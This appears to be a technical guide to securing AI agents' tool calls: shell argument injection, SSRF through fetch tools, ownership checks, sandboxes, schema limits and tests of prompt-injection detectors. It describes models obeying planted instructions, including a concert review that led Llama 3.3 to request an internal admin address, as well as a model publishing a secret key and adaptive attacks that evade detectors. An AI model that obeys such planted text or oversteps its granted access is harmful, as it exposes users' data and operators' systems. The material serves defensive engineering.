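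| `O'Brien` | The quotation never closes, and the shell reports an error | The label reads "O'Brien" |
| `Byrne; date` | The shell prints a label for Byrne, then runs a second program, `date` | The label reads "Byrne; date" |
| `--copies=500` | The program reads an option asking for 500 copies | The program reads an option asking for 500 copies |

The list fixes where each argument begins and ends, much as a prepared statement fixes the structure of a query. It would have prevented a fault of the kind in the third row that was found in aws-mcp-server, a tool for running Amazon cloud commands.

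According to Python's documentation, the `subprocess` module never starts a shell unless the programmer asks for one, so every character can safely reach the other program. Batch files on Windows are an exception, because the operating system may run them through a shell even if the code supplied a list, and Python then adds no escaping. For a programmer who means to run a batch file with outside text, the documentation suggests `shell=True` so that Python escapes the special characters, although that setting is best avoided elsewhere. It would be simpler for the shop not to pass model output to batch files.

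### Arguments that act as options or programs

The last row of the table fails both ways because many programs treat an argument that starts with a hyphen as an option. MITRE's *CWE-88* calls this argument injection and gives an example of a check that misses it. The example code accepts only letters, digits, underscores and hyphens in a file name, which rules out both path traversal and shell injection. But it also accepts `-aR`, which makes the listing program show everything in the folder and all its subfolders. MITRE also records a Python tool that had no shell injection fault in how it ran Git but accepted values beginning with a hyphen, which could have let an attacker run code.

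There are several remedies:

- **Call a library function instead of a separate program.** The function has no command-line options for a value to imitate.
- **Put `--` before the outside value,** as in `["print-label", "--", name]`. Many programs treat everything after it as plain arguments, but the programmer has to confirm that this one does.
- **Require the first character to be a letter or digit.** This suits file names that the shop chooses itself. It is less suitable for customers' names, since the Dutch surname 't Hooft begins with an apostrophe.
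- **Convert the value to the type it should have and check its range.** If the model may choose the number of copies, the code can accept a whole number from 1 to 5 and write the option itself.

Some arguments are dangerous because the program executes them. The list `["python", "-c", text]` passes the text to Python as a single argument, and Python runs it as code. Shells and database clients have similar options. An allow-list of program names can therefore protect less than it seems to. MITRE lists a case in which an injected `-exec` option made one program run others.

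Commands are safer when the programmer fixes the program and its options and the model supplies only the remaining values. For example, `print_label(name)` is much easier to check than `run_command(text)`. A coding assistant needs the second kind of tool because it has to run code that it has just written. Everything such code will do can't be predicted from the arguments alone, so the application has to run it in a sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections available to a program.

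### A tool that fetches web addresses

A server can often reach addresses that its visitors can't. If a tool fetches any address the model supplies, an outsider may be able to use it to make requests from inside the company's network, a fault called server-side request forgery (SSRF). Mozilla's *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* gives the example of a service meant to fetch pictures that also fetches pages from the company's intranet and, if given a `file://` address, may read files on the server.

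Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built TicketOracle, their test application for concert tickets, around such a tool. The machine running TicketOracle also ran an administrative service that held user records and could delete them. That service accepted connections only from the machine itself, at the address 127.0.0.1. Outsiders could not connect to it, but the assistant's tool could because the assistant ran on the same machine.

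An April 2026 test put four kinds of direct request to seven models, ten times each. The requests were to check whether a port was open, read the user records, make an unauthorised change such as deleting a user, and make a change through an address that returns an empty reply. Llama 3.3 complied all 40 times, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Gemini 3 Pro Preview refused the port check and the change through the empty-reply address, but made the unauthorised change in all ten attempts.

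Adding a list of permitted addresses to the prompt stopped the direct requests on every model. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian then planted a concert review claiming that the list now included an administrative address. Six models ignored it, but Llama 3.3 obeyed it in all ten attempts, compared with six out of ten in the test without the list. The planted text differed between the two tests, so the list may not have caused the increase. The attempts also shared one conversation, so they weren't independent. Even so, Llama 3.3 fetched an address it had been instructed to refuse, whereas ordinary code checking the address against the same list would have blocked it.

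A better tool doesn't accept addresses at all:

```
fetch(url)               the model writes the whole address
fetch_event(event_id)    the code builds the address from a number
```

The code for the second tool checks that the event number is a whole number, finds the event in the database and adds its number to a fixed address, giving something like `https://events.example/events/42`. The type check is necessary because, if the code accepted any text, `../admin/users` could change the address in the same way as it changes a file path. A planted review could still lead the model to ask about the wrong concert, but the model can't choose the server or the page, so the review could no longer direct a request to the administrative service.

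An assistant that reads pages across the web does have to accept addresses, and its code needs more steps:

1. **Parse the address and reduce the host to a standard form,** then compare the scheme, host and port with the permitted ones as separate values. Comparing the text repeats the mistake with sibling folders, because `https://events.example.other.example` begins with `https://events.example` but belongs to `other.example`.
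2. **Look up the host's numerical address and refuse private ones.** These include 127.0.0.1, ranges such as those beginning with 10 or 192.168, and 169.254.169.254, where machines at several cloud providers can obtain their credentials.
3. **Connect to the numerical address that passed the check.** The owner of a domain can make it point to a harmless machine during the check and an internal one a moment later. This is the same gap between check and use as with files.
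4. **Treat every redirect as a new address.** A permitted site can forward the request to an internal one, so the code should either refuse redirects or repeat all the steps for each.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes these problems for addresses that a program fetches during login, but they apply equally to a tool that fetches pages. It advises developers not to write their own test for private addresses, because the same address can take many forms and home-made code often misses some. An assistant that may visit any public site can't limit the hosts in step 1, but it can still limit the scheme and port and carry out the other steps.

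Network rules can protect internal services if this code has a bug. OWASP's *A10 2021 Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* (2021) recommends a firewall that blocks all but essential internal traffic by default. Another option is to send every outgoing request through a proxy, a separate program that refuses internal destinations. But a firewall between machines would not have protected TicketOracle, because a request to 127.0.0.1 never leaves the machine. Mozilla advises against running a service that fetches addresses alongside sensitive services. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian add that an administrative service should require a login, even if its network position seems to protect it.

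### Taking authority from the session

Suppose the shop's refund tool takes an order number, an amount and a customer number, and checks that the order belongs to that customer. O'Brien is logged in, but the model enters another customer's order, 7716, and that customer's number. The check passes because it only compares two values the model supplied.

The code should therefore take the customer number from the login, as in the shop's database query, and not from an argument. The server records the login in a session that the model can't change. The same applies to permissions, because an argument such as `is_manager: true` shows only that the model wrote those words.

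Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a public report of a chatbot that looked up orders without checking whose they were. The order numbers followed a predictable pattern, and an outsider obtained other customers' email and delivery addresses, including details for several orders at once. Checking that each order belonged to the session's user would have stopped this even if the outsider knew every order number, whereas random order numbers and a limit on requests would only have slowed it down.

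MCP servers need the same check for identifiers they create themselves, such as the number of a shopping basket. The specification calls such an identifier "a name, not a capability", meaning that knowing it doesn't give someone the right to use it. The server should store the basket under a user number taken from the verified login token, and refuse to open it for anyone else. It must also reject tokens issued for a different service. If a server has no logins, anyone who has the identifier can use the basket, so the identifier needs to be hard to guess and to expire.

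The session doesn't establish who wrote an instruction. If a user asks an assistant to read their email and carry out the tasks in it, a stranger's message can trigger actions under the user's authority. Adam and colleagues list this as an open problem. A tool should therefore have no more rights than the user, and most tools need far fewer. The label printer doesn't need access to payments, and an MCP server can leave the refund tool off the list it sends to users who aren't allowed to use it.

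### Finding and limiting a tool's effects

These checks depend on the shop knowing what its tools do, and a tool from another company may do more than described. Adam and colleagues at Brown University give the example of a tool that writes text to a file, as described, but also sends its name and the size of the text to a service that collects usage statistics. That may be acceptable for a public project but not for a company's private code.

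The same action can be right in one task and wrong in another, which limits the common precaution of putting the whole MCP server in a sandbox with a fixed policy. Adam and colleagues observed Claude 4.5 Haiku copy a settings file containing a secret key into a project and later publish the project on GitHub. The user had asked it to publish the project, so a sandbox that blocked all network access would have made the assistant useless for that task.

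Their design divides the work into three parts:

```
Before use        Code analysis lists the effects a tool can have
At each call      A policy engine refuses the call or sends it with limits
At each effect    A small sandbox checks the actual value, then acts or fails
```

**Code analysis** uses a program, but no model, to examine the tool's source code without running it. The program considers every path that execution could take, looks for calls to functions that have effects such as writing files or opening network connections, and produces a summary. For the file tool, the summary shows that the text can end up both in a file and on the network. The analysis can't determine which file the tool will write, because the file path arrives only with the call, so on its own it would have to treat every file as a possible target.

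The tool's developer replaces each function that has an outside effect with a small sandbox, a version of the function that checks the call's limits before acting. Just before writing a file, for example, the sandbox compares the actual path with those limits and fails if the path is outside them. Each call carries its own limits, so one server can handle several users at once. Because a developer might forget a sandbox or ignore the limits, a second pass of the analysis confirms that the sandboxes are in place and that no code can alter the limits before they reach a sandbox.

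The **policy engine** runs in the user's application, not on the tool's server, and compares the summary with a policy before each call. A policy might forbid everything except writing inside the workspace, and forbid network access whenever the task involves sensitive data. The engine refuses the call if the tool has a forbidden effect that no sandbox limits. Otherwise, it sends the call and the sandbox limits.

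Adam and colleagues built a prototype for tools written in Rust, a programming language, and tested it on three scenarios. In the first, an assistant saves a secret key in a settings file and adds instructions to the user's `.bashrc`. In the second, a programmer works on private code with a tool that may secretly send usage statistics. The third is the GitHub case. Each scenario had one version that should succeed and another with a harmful effect. They recorded sessions with two Claude Haiku models and replayed them under four kinds of protection:

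| Protection | Intended versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One sandbox around the whole server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Analysis, small sandboxes and policy engine | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The single sandbox blocked the intended change to `.bashrc` because its fixed policy protects such files. It also missed both leaks over the network. Code analysis alone blocked the intended change too, because it couldn't determine which files the tool would write. The full design could handle the GitHub case by either cutting off the network or hiding the settings file. With the file hidden, the rest of the project still reached GitHub.

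Adam and colleagues call these results preliminary. Six replayed sessions can show that the parts work together, but not how often they would fail in ordinary use or against an attacker who had studied them. The prototype was also given a ready-made policy for each request. In practice, a person or another model would have to write that policy and judge whether a particular file is sensitive, and the experiment didn't test this step.

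The design has practical limits too. Tool developers have to change their code. Many tools are written in Python or JavaScript, which are harder to analyse reliably than Rust, so the engine would probably block more calls that are harmless. The analysis can't follow what happens inside a shell command, a database or a web service. Network limits apply to whole domains, so the prototype can't let an assistant read a social media site without also letting it post there. The user's application also needs proof that the server is running the analysed code, which requires special hardware. If the engine blocks the last of several calls, the effects of the earlier ones remain.

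*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of a different policy layer, Progent, which checks each tool call against rules about permitted tools and arguments. The test used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and three simulated workplaces from AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks with planted instructions. Progent reduced the average success rate of the attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to make Progent loosen its rules succeeded 2.6% of the time, but this rate may be lower simply because the agent was less likely to follow the attack's milder wording.

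The agent also completed fewer tasks, down from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. In one of the three workplaces no attack succeeded even without Progent, yet adding it roughly halved the number of completed tasks. A model wrote and updated the rules in this test, which accounts for the extra calls, so only the enforcement was deterministic. Narisetty and colleagues work for a company that develops security tools for agents, and they describe the test as one small result on a weak model. A shop that writes a few fixed rules for its own tools avoids the model calls needed to generate them.

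### Run, refuse or ask a person

The application's code can sort each call into one of three groups by looking at the tool, the actual values and the session:

1. **Refuse** the call if the tool isn't on the allow-list, a value fails its check or the user lacks the necessary right.
2. **Ask a person** if the rules permit the call but it is large, hard to undo or dependent on a fact that the code can't check.
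3. **Run** everything else.

The order matters, because nobody should receive a request to approve something that the rules already forbid. Here is how the shop might sort some calls while O'Brien is logged in, if it allows automatic refunds of up to 10 per order:

| Call | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Look up order 7715 | Run | It is O'Brien's order, and nothing changes |
| Look up order 7716 | Refuse | It belongs to another customer |
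| Refund 5 on order 7715 | Run | The amount is within the payment and the automatic limit |
| Refund 40 on order 7715 | Ask an employee | O'Brien paid 40, but the code can't tell whether a key is missing |
| Refund 400 on order 7715 | Refuse | O'Brien paid only 40 |
| Run a shell command | Refuse | The shop's assistant has no such tool |

The same refund tool appears in all three groups, so a rule based only on the tool's name would be too coarse. The limit must apply to the total refunded on an order. Otherwise the model could retry a refused refund in smaller amounts, and eight refunds of 5 would add up to 40 without anyone's approval. The approval request must also go to an employee, not to O'Brien, who would approve it.

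The MCP specification goes further and recommends that a person should always be able to deny a tool call. Adam and colleagues warn that asking about every call tires people out. How well people judge the requests they read is a separate question. Asking only about the second group at least reduces the number of requests. The employee should see the actual order and amount, not the model's summary of them. After approval, the code should repeat the value check, in case another refund has gone through in the meantime, and then run exactly the call that was approved.

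## Experiments on correct types with wrong values

Tool calls usually come with a type check, because each tool's schema lists the arguments and their types. In the keyboard shop, a refund of 400 on an order of 40 passes that check. Several experiments published in 2026 measured how often models write output that, like this refund, has the right form but the wrong content.

### What a schema cannot express

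A schema defines which forms a value may take, so a program can check the value using only the schema. Permission also depends on facts outside the value, such as who owns an order, what is in stock and how much the shop has already refunded.

Suppose the model requests a refund of 40 on order 7715, and an employee approves it. An hour later the model sends the same call again. The shop should pay the first refund and refuse the second, but a schema gives both calls the same result, so it is wrong about one of them. A schema computes f(v) from the value v alone, while permission is p(v, u, s), where u is the user and s is the current state of the records. If p can change while v stays the same, no schema can match it, however detailed.

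An application could write a new schema for each request that lists only O'Brien's order numbers and caps the refund at the amount still refundable. This usefully narrows the model's choices, but the code has to look up the orders and payments first. The schema therefore contains the result of a value check, which may be out of date by the time the refund function runs.

### How constrained decoding fixes the form

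Many providers offer structured output, which makes a model's reply follow the developer's schema, usually through constrained decoding. A model writes one token at a time, choosing each from candidates that have different probabilities. Before each choice, the decoder removes every candidate that would break the schema. In a refund call, the model can write a digit after `"amount":` but not a letter. Once it has written 40, it can add another 0 or close the bracket, because the schema permits both 40 and 400.

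The decoder works from the schema and the text so far, and has no access to the shop's payment records. Even if the model read the order record earlier in the conversation, it still has to copy the amount correctly. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) also say in *The Structured Output Benchmark* that constrained decoding deals only with syntax.

Code should still validate the reply, since a model can reach its length limit before it closes the last bracket. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), a dataset for extracting information from web pages, includes a test of two commercial models in their providers' structured-output modes. Over 2,761 examples, GPT-5.6 followed the schema 98.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 98.3%.

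### A refund, one check at a time

Suppose O'Brien is logged in, paid 40 for order 7715 and has already had 5 back. The shop's dearest keyboard costs 500. The refund call contains an order number, written as text, and an amount. The shop adds five checks in turn, and each catches a call that the earlier ones let through:

| Check added | Bad call it catches | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Type: the order is text and the amount is a number | Order `7715`, amount "forty" | The schema |
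| Pattern: the order number is exactly four digits | Order `7715 OR 1=1`, amount 5 | The schema |
| Range: the amount is from 0.01 to 500 | Order `7715`, amount −5 | The schema |
| Ownership: the order belongs to the logged-in customer | Order `7716`, amount 5 | The login and the order record |
| Remaining balance: the amount is no more than 35 | Order `7715`, amount 400 | The payment and all earlier refunds |

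The balance check also refuses a refund of 40, which a comparison with the original payment would allow.

Even the range check is easy to get wrong. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) describes ScopeGate, which checks each tool call against rules set by the application's operator. An early version accepted NaN, a special value meaning "not a number". NaN is never greater than the limit, so code that refuses only amounts above the limit lets it through. The corrected version accepts only finite amounts within the range.

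If two calls arrive together, the balance check could read 35 remaining for both, so the code should check the balance and reserve the money in a single database transaction. The payment service might also fail without reporting whether it sent the money. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing rules about agents' tool calls, counts a permitted attempt against its quota even if the outcome is unknown. At the shop, this would prevent a double refund but might leave O'Brien waiting until an employee investigated. ScopeGate requires a unique key for such calls, which lets a payment service recognise a repeated request.

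ScopeGate's published checks would not stop the refund of 400 if the operator had set a ceiling of 500. The ceiling applies to each call separately, and the rules stay fixed throughout a conversation, so they can't account for a changing balance. The refund function needs to look up the balance itself.

Developers have to add such checks themselves. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of LangChain, LlamaIndex and the agent toolkit from Stripe, a payment company. All three limit which tools or actions the model can use, but by default none checks the argument values against a policy before running the call. Stripe's restricted keys usefully limit the kinds of operation available, but they don't check whether a customer is owed a particular amount.

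Checks on other tools need different facts. For email, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends distinguishing drafts from sent messages, and user-approved recipients from model-inferred ones. Both kinds of recipient can have valid addresses.

A second model is a poor substitute for these lookups. *Gecko* (2026), a simulated environment in which agents can refine their tool calls, uses a model to check whether arguments are sensible, for instance whether an interest rate lies between 0 and 1. The model is instructed to accept a value when in doubt. That may suit a simulator, but a payment function should refuse when in doubt, as ScopeGate does. Even with stricter instructions, the model would need the order record, which shows that O'Brien paid 40, to detect the error, because 400 is a sensible price for a keyboard.

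Some mistakes pass all five checks. If O'Brien complains about order 7715 and the model writes 7702, another of O'Brien's orders, the number is well formed, the owner is right and there may be enough money left to refund. The shop's records don't show which keyboard lost a key, so only O'Brien or an employee who reads the complaint could notice the mistake.

### Well-formed order numbers

The shop chatbot that gave out other customers' email and delivery addresses lacked a check that the order belonged to the customer asking. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian take the case from a November 2025 report by Sumit Shah. The shop's order numbers had three fixed letters and six digits, so there were only a million possibilities to guess from.

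Every successful request contained a real, correctly written order number, which would have passed a type or pattern check. Binding the number as an SQL parameter wouldn't have stopped these requests either.

If the lookup searches only the current user's orders, another user's order number returns the same "not found" as a number that doesn't exist, so the reply doesn't reveal which numbers are in use.

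Tenable (2026), a security company, reported a similar flaw in a chatbot from Yuma AI that several online shops use. Without logging in, anyone could enter an order number or a customer's email address and see what was bought and the delivery address. Tenable listed no known solution. Without a login, the software has no user to compare with the order's owner, but the shop could email a code to the address on the order and require the visitor to enter it. Two cases are too few to estimate how common the fault is, but shops have put chatbots with this fault in front of customers.

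### OrderBench: valid orders that a restaurant should refuse

Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, measured the gap between producing output in a valid form and getting the order right. The test set, OrderBench, contains 300 requests to an imaginary restaurant with a seven-item menu. The requests are divided equally into ten groups, including simple orders, changes to a dish, allergies and unavailable items. The model has to return the items, the customer's allergies and diet, and a decision to accept the order, ask a question or refuse for safety. Ordinary code then compares the result with a prepared answer.

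Four open models handled each request twice, which made 2,400 calls. In one mode the prompt contained the schema as text. In the other the provider also enforced it. The first figure in each cell is for the prompt alone and the second is with enforcement:

| Model | Valid form | Correct order | Unsafe acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% / 100% | 83.0% / 81.3% | 0.3% / 0.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100% / 100% | 31.3% / 30.7% | 15.0% / 14.3% |
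| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.7% / 100% | 31.7% / 36.0% | 13.3% / 8.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91.7% / 100% | 0.0% / 2.0% | 45.0% / 41.7% |

An unsafe acceptance is an order the model accepted even though it included an allergen the customer had named, broke the customer's diet or asked for something unavailable. For example, Gemma accepted satay noodles for a customer with a peanut allergy. Enforcing the schema made every reply valid and reduced unsafe acceptances for the two smallest models, but Gemma still accepted 125 orders it should have stopped.

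The "correct order" column is stricter than its name suggests, because leaving out a default size or recording a dietary need inexactly counts as a failure. With enforcement, GPT-OSS made the right decision to accept, ask or refuse in 98.7% of cases, so nearly all its failures were in the details. Li warns against reading the rates as estimates for a real restaurant, since the menu is tiny and each request is a single message. Larger models or better prompts would probably improve the results.

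Li recommends checking each order against the menu and the safety rules, and asking the customer instead of guessing when a check fails. These checks would catch many of the worst errors. With the schema enforced, the four models together accepted 51.7% of the requests for unavailable items, and a menu lookup could reject all of those requests. A lookup could also block the order for satay noodles, provided the model had recorded the peanut allergy or the restaurant already had it on file.

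The check couldn't catch every failure in the benchmark. One customer asked for two vegan bowls, only one of them with avocado, and Qwen3 ordered avocado in both. OrderBench detected the mistake by comparing the order with the correct answer. A restaurant has no such answer to compare with, and another customer might well want avocado in both bowls. The practical remedy is to show the customer the order before sending it to the kitchen.

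### When enforcing the form changes the answer

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) found that enforcing a schema made a small model's calls correct less often. In the test, Qwen2.5-1.5B received 200 requests to book meetings. When only the prompt described the format, every reply was valid and 91.5% of the bookings were correct. When the decoder enforced the format, every reply was still valid, but only 48.0% of the bookings were correct.

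Of the 104 failures with enforcement, 102 had only the duration wrong. In one, a request for a 30-minute meeting became a booking for 180 minutes, with the right person, date, time and topic. The schema required a whole number of at least 1, so 180 passed. A maximum of 120 would have stopped that booking, but it would also have blocked requests for three-hour meetings.

Ray suggests that a rigid format can leave a small model too little room to work out an answer. A larger experiment with three small models and short puzzles fits this explanation. Enforcing the format raised the share of valid replies from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. One of the three models improved, however, because it had often broken the format without enforcement. In a smaller trial, the model did best when it solved the problem first and then put the answer into the required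 format. Ray tested no model with more than 3 billion parameters (the learned numbers inside a model), so the loss of accuracy may not occur in the much larger models behind most commercial assistants.

Tests on somewhat larger models gave mixed results. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, used the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of whether a model picks the right function and arguments. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already wrote valid calls every time, and enforcing the schema left their accuracy unchanged at about 55%. Enforcement raised Qwen3-8B's share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but its share of correct calls only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Verma thinks the gain came from calls that had the right content but faulty formatting. In a separate test, enforcement lowered Llama's accuracy by 25.3 percentage points and Qwen's by only 1.2, so developers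 need to measure the effect on the model they plan to use.

Verma also tested requests for which none of the available functions was suitable. Qwen correctly made no call in 91.5% of cases, but Mistral did so in only 46.0%. A call that should never have happened can still have valid arguments, so checking its form won't reveal the mistake.

Stronger models make the same kind of error when they extract facts from documents. Singh and Khurdula's group gave 21 models questions about encyclopedia passages, scanned pages and meetings, all supplied as text. Nearly all the replies followed the schema. The best model got 83.0% of the individual values right on the passages, 67.2% on the scanned pages and 23.7% on the meetings. GPT-5.4, which came first overall, followed the schema in 99.3% of its replies, but only 46.9% of its replies had every value right.

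These scores probably overstate the practical errors. "United States" counts as wrong if the expected answer is "American", and the right items in the wrong order also lose marks. Singh and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning where they could, which may also have lowered the scores. Even so, if one invoice total in ten were wrong, a company that pays invoices automatically would have a serious problem.

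OrderBench and the tests by Ray, Verma and Singh's group measure errors that occur when nobody plants instructions or tries to choose a harmful value. The results show that valid form is weak evidence of a correct value even without an attacker, but the error rates can't predict how often an attacker would succeed. An attacker who can influence an argument needs only one wrong value that fits the schema, and can choose it deliberately.

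### What narrow types prevent

Type checks still have security value. An integer can't contain an apostrophe, a slash or a second command, so a strict integer check stops `2 OR 1=1` from reaching a query. A closed list, such as the shop's sort options, limits what a model can choose even when it is following planted instructions. Neither check has to recognise an attack, so an attacker can't get past it by rewording the attack.

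A type check prevents injection at a sink if every value it permits is harmless there. Allowing any string provides no protection. A pattern can provide it, but developers have to write the pattern carefully. In JSON Schema, the standard language for these schemas, `\d{4}` accepts any text that contains four digits in a row, while `^\d{4}$` accepts only four digits and nothing else. Even an integer may need a minimum of 0, because a command-line program may read −5 as an option.

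*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) tested schema validation alone against untrusted text meant to influence tool calls. Validation reduced the use of malicious destinations to zero and allowed all the harmless calls. But untrusted text could still supply values for fields that controlled what the program did, and the rate of unauthorised actions remained 100%.

A stricter check in the same study also tracked where each value came from. Text from an untrusted source could fill a file-path argument after passing the path check, but it couldn't fill the field that recorded approval, even though "approved" was a valid string. Across 192 cases, this check blocked every unauthorised action and allowed every harmless call. The study used hand-picked cases, so the perfect score shows that the rule worked as designed but doesn't give a failure rate for deployed systems.

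Mellafe Zuvic also tested ScopeGate against attacks. Two models, GLM-4.5-Air and GPT-4o mini, read a fraudulent message and each tried to send a payment to the wrong account in all ten trials. The account number was well formed but wasn't on the operator's list, so ScopeGate refused every attempt. This check doesn't depend on how persuasive the message is, so the tests were more useful for finding bugs in ScopeGate's own code, such as the NaN bug.

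A type check is enough when every value it accepts is harmless at the destination and any user may choose any of those values at any time. The sort order of a product list meets both conditions. An order number meets only the first, because a number such as 7716 is harmless in a SQL query but may refer to another user's order.

### A scanner that counts type tests as sanitising

Some security software treats a type test as stronger evidence than it is. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents a scanner that looks for security flaws in the Python code of AI agents. The scanner traces outside text through a function to see whether it reaches a dangerous operation, such as running a command or a database query, and gives each possible flaw a confidence score.

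The scanner counts three things as sanitising: quoting a value for a shell, binding it as an SQL parameter, and calling `isinstance()`, the Python function that tests a value's type. Any of them cuts a flaw's score to a fifth. A flaw in a tool function starts at 0.90, so its score falls to 0.18. Unless other adjustments raise the score to at least 0.30, the scanner hides the flaw as a likely false alarm.

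This makes sense for some type tests but not for others:

```
isinstance(order, int)    leaves no room for SQL or shell syntax
isinstance(name, str)     accepts any text
```

The published rule treats the two tests alike, so if a function confirms that a name is a string and then joins the name into a shell command, the scanner could hide a real injection flaw. A better rule would lower the score only when the test restricts the value to a type that can't contain instructions for that sink.

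On a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built, the scanner still found 40 of 42 known flaws, with six false alarms, while two general-purpose scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, found 10 and 11. Reducing false alarms is a reasonable aim, since developers tend to ignore a scanner that raises too many. But the published totals don't show how many of the samples, if any, contained a type test that failed to remove the flaw.

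Tracing text to dangerous operations also won't find a missing ownership check. If the order-lookup chatbot bound its order numbers correctly, the scanner would correctly report no injection in that query, but the chatbot would still give out other customers' addresses. A developer could find this with a short test that logs in as one customer and asks for another's order.

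## Experiments on general filters

Each value check on a refund needs a fact from the shop's records. A general filter needs none, which makes it easy to add to any application. Researchers have tested several techniques under the name of filters or guardrails, and most of them act on text going into the model, not on what comes out:

| Technique | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Usually on text the model is about to read, sometimes on its reply | Scores the text and raises an alarm above a threshold |
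| Cleaning model | On text the model is about to read | Rewrites the text without the suspicious parts |
| Rules in the prompt | Inside the model | Instruct the model to refuse certain requests |
| String search | On the model's reply | Blocks a reply that contains a listed string |

Results from testing filters on input may not apply to output. An input detector looks for instructions aimed at a model, such as a line in a product review telling the assistant to pay a refund. If the attack succeeds, the output may be only `refund: 400`, which contains no sign of the attack.

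Tests of classifiers on model output can be very small. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (2026) describes a classifier for replies, added after a model answered a harmful request with dangerous commands in ordinary text. The existing checks applied only to tool calls, and the model had made none. In a test on seven saved replies, the classifier caught all four dangerous ones and passed all three harmless ones. A classifier that catches only half of dangerous replies would still have a one in sixteen chance of catching all four.

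### Fifteen detectors on tool results

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen detectors on the text an agent receives from its tools. The tasks came from AgentDojo and from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task without a model or an attack, so any alarm on the results was false. Liu then planted instructions in the data, repeated the calls and labelled every result that changed as an attack. A third set, BIPIA, contains emails, tables and programming answers with planted instructions.

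A lower alarm threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. In this selection from the results, the false alarms are at each detector's default threshold. The last three columns show how many attacks it caught with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless texts:

| Detector | Harmless results flagged (AgentDojo / τ-bench) | Tasks stopped (AgentDojo / τ-bench) | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
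|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% / 0.7% | 0.0% / 1.6% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% / 0.0% | 2.1% / 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% / 46.2% | 17.5% / 67.7% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% / 11.0% | 59.8% / 20.9% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% / 66.9% | 69.1% / 80.3% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

One detector outside this selection flagged 93.1% of the harmless τ-bench results. The false alarms were often on plain records. PIGuard gave its highest score, 1.00, to a message containing only a notice that a password had been updated. Tests on ordinary prose would not have revealed the problem, since ProtectAI v2 flagged just 1.2% of business emails.

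PIGuard's training data helps explain its uneven results. It included 1,116 texts from BIPIA, where PIGuard did best. It also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts instead of parts of a tool result. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the τ-bench attacks that used one of those 53 instructions and 55.8% of the rest, so training on the wording didn't help. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks after training on instructions planted in documents and tool results, and Liu found no exact overlap between that training data and the tests.

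Detectors therefore seem to work best on text in a form like their training examples. If their results change this much between kinds of tool record, those results are a poor guide to how well detectors would work on SQL queries, file names or refund amounts. Liu regards the detection rates as upper bounds, because the attacks were fixed in advance and a real attacker could adapt to the detector.

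### Larger models as detectors

Recent general-purpose models also make many mistakes as detectors. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave sixteen models 18,350 web pages to classify. Half contained a planted instruction, usually one that had appeared on a real website, and the other half were the same pages without it.

GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score of these models but wrongly flagged 13.8% to 15.1% of the clean pages, depending on the format. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged only 3.8% to 4.8%, but its accuracy on HTML pages implies that it missed about a fifth of the attacks there, while GPT-6 Astra missed under 4%.

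Chen and colleagues also trained a small detector on pages from the same collection. On HTML, it flagged 1.35% of clean pages and missed about 2% of attacks. It cost roughly a hundredth as much as the cheapest frontier model they priced. Liu's results suggest it may do less well on pages from outside the collection.

A separate detection step can still help. In 74% of cases where a model followed an instruction planted in a page during a task, the same model flagged the page when asked only to classify it.

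### Attackers who adapt

Testing a defence only against fixed attacks can make it look much more effective than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested four detectors against attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports a similar fall in a much smaller test, in which one detector caught 19 of 20 fixed attacks but none of 20 adapted ones. Adding that detector to an existing set of patterns also raised false alarms on 339 harmless prompts from 3 to 13.

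In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report much lower attack rates with DataFilter, a model that receives the user's request and the outside text and returns the text without any planted instructions. To train it, they took about 19,000 ordinary examples, inserted an instruction from one example into the text of another, and taught the model to reproduce the original text. They also included unaltered examples so that it would learn to leave harmless text alone.

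DataFilter needs the user's request because many harmless texts contain instructions, such as an email listing the week's tasks. An earlier version without the request stopped every AgentDojo attack by deleting anything that resembled an instruction, but it also deleted useful text. The final version reduced the average success rate of attacks from over 40% to about 2% across several benchmarks. When there was no attack, an agent completed 79.4% of AgentDojo tasks with the filter and 81.4% without it. Two detectors in the same test reduced the completion rate to 71.1% and 36.6%.

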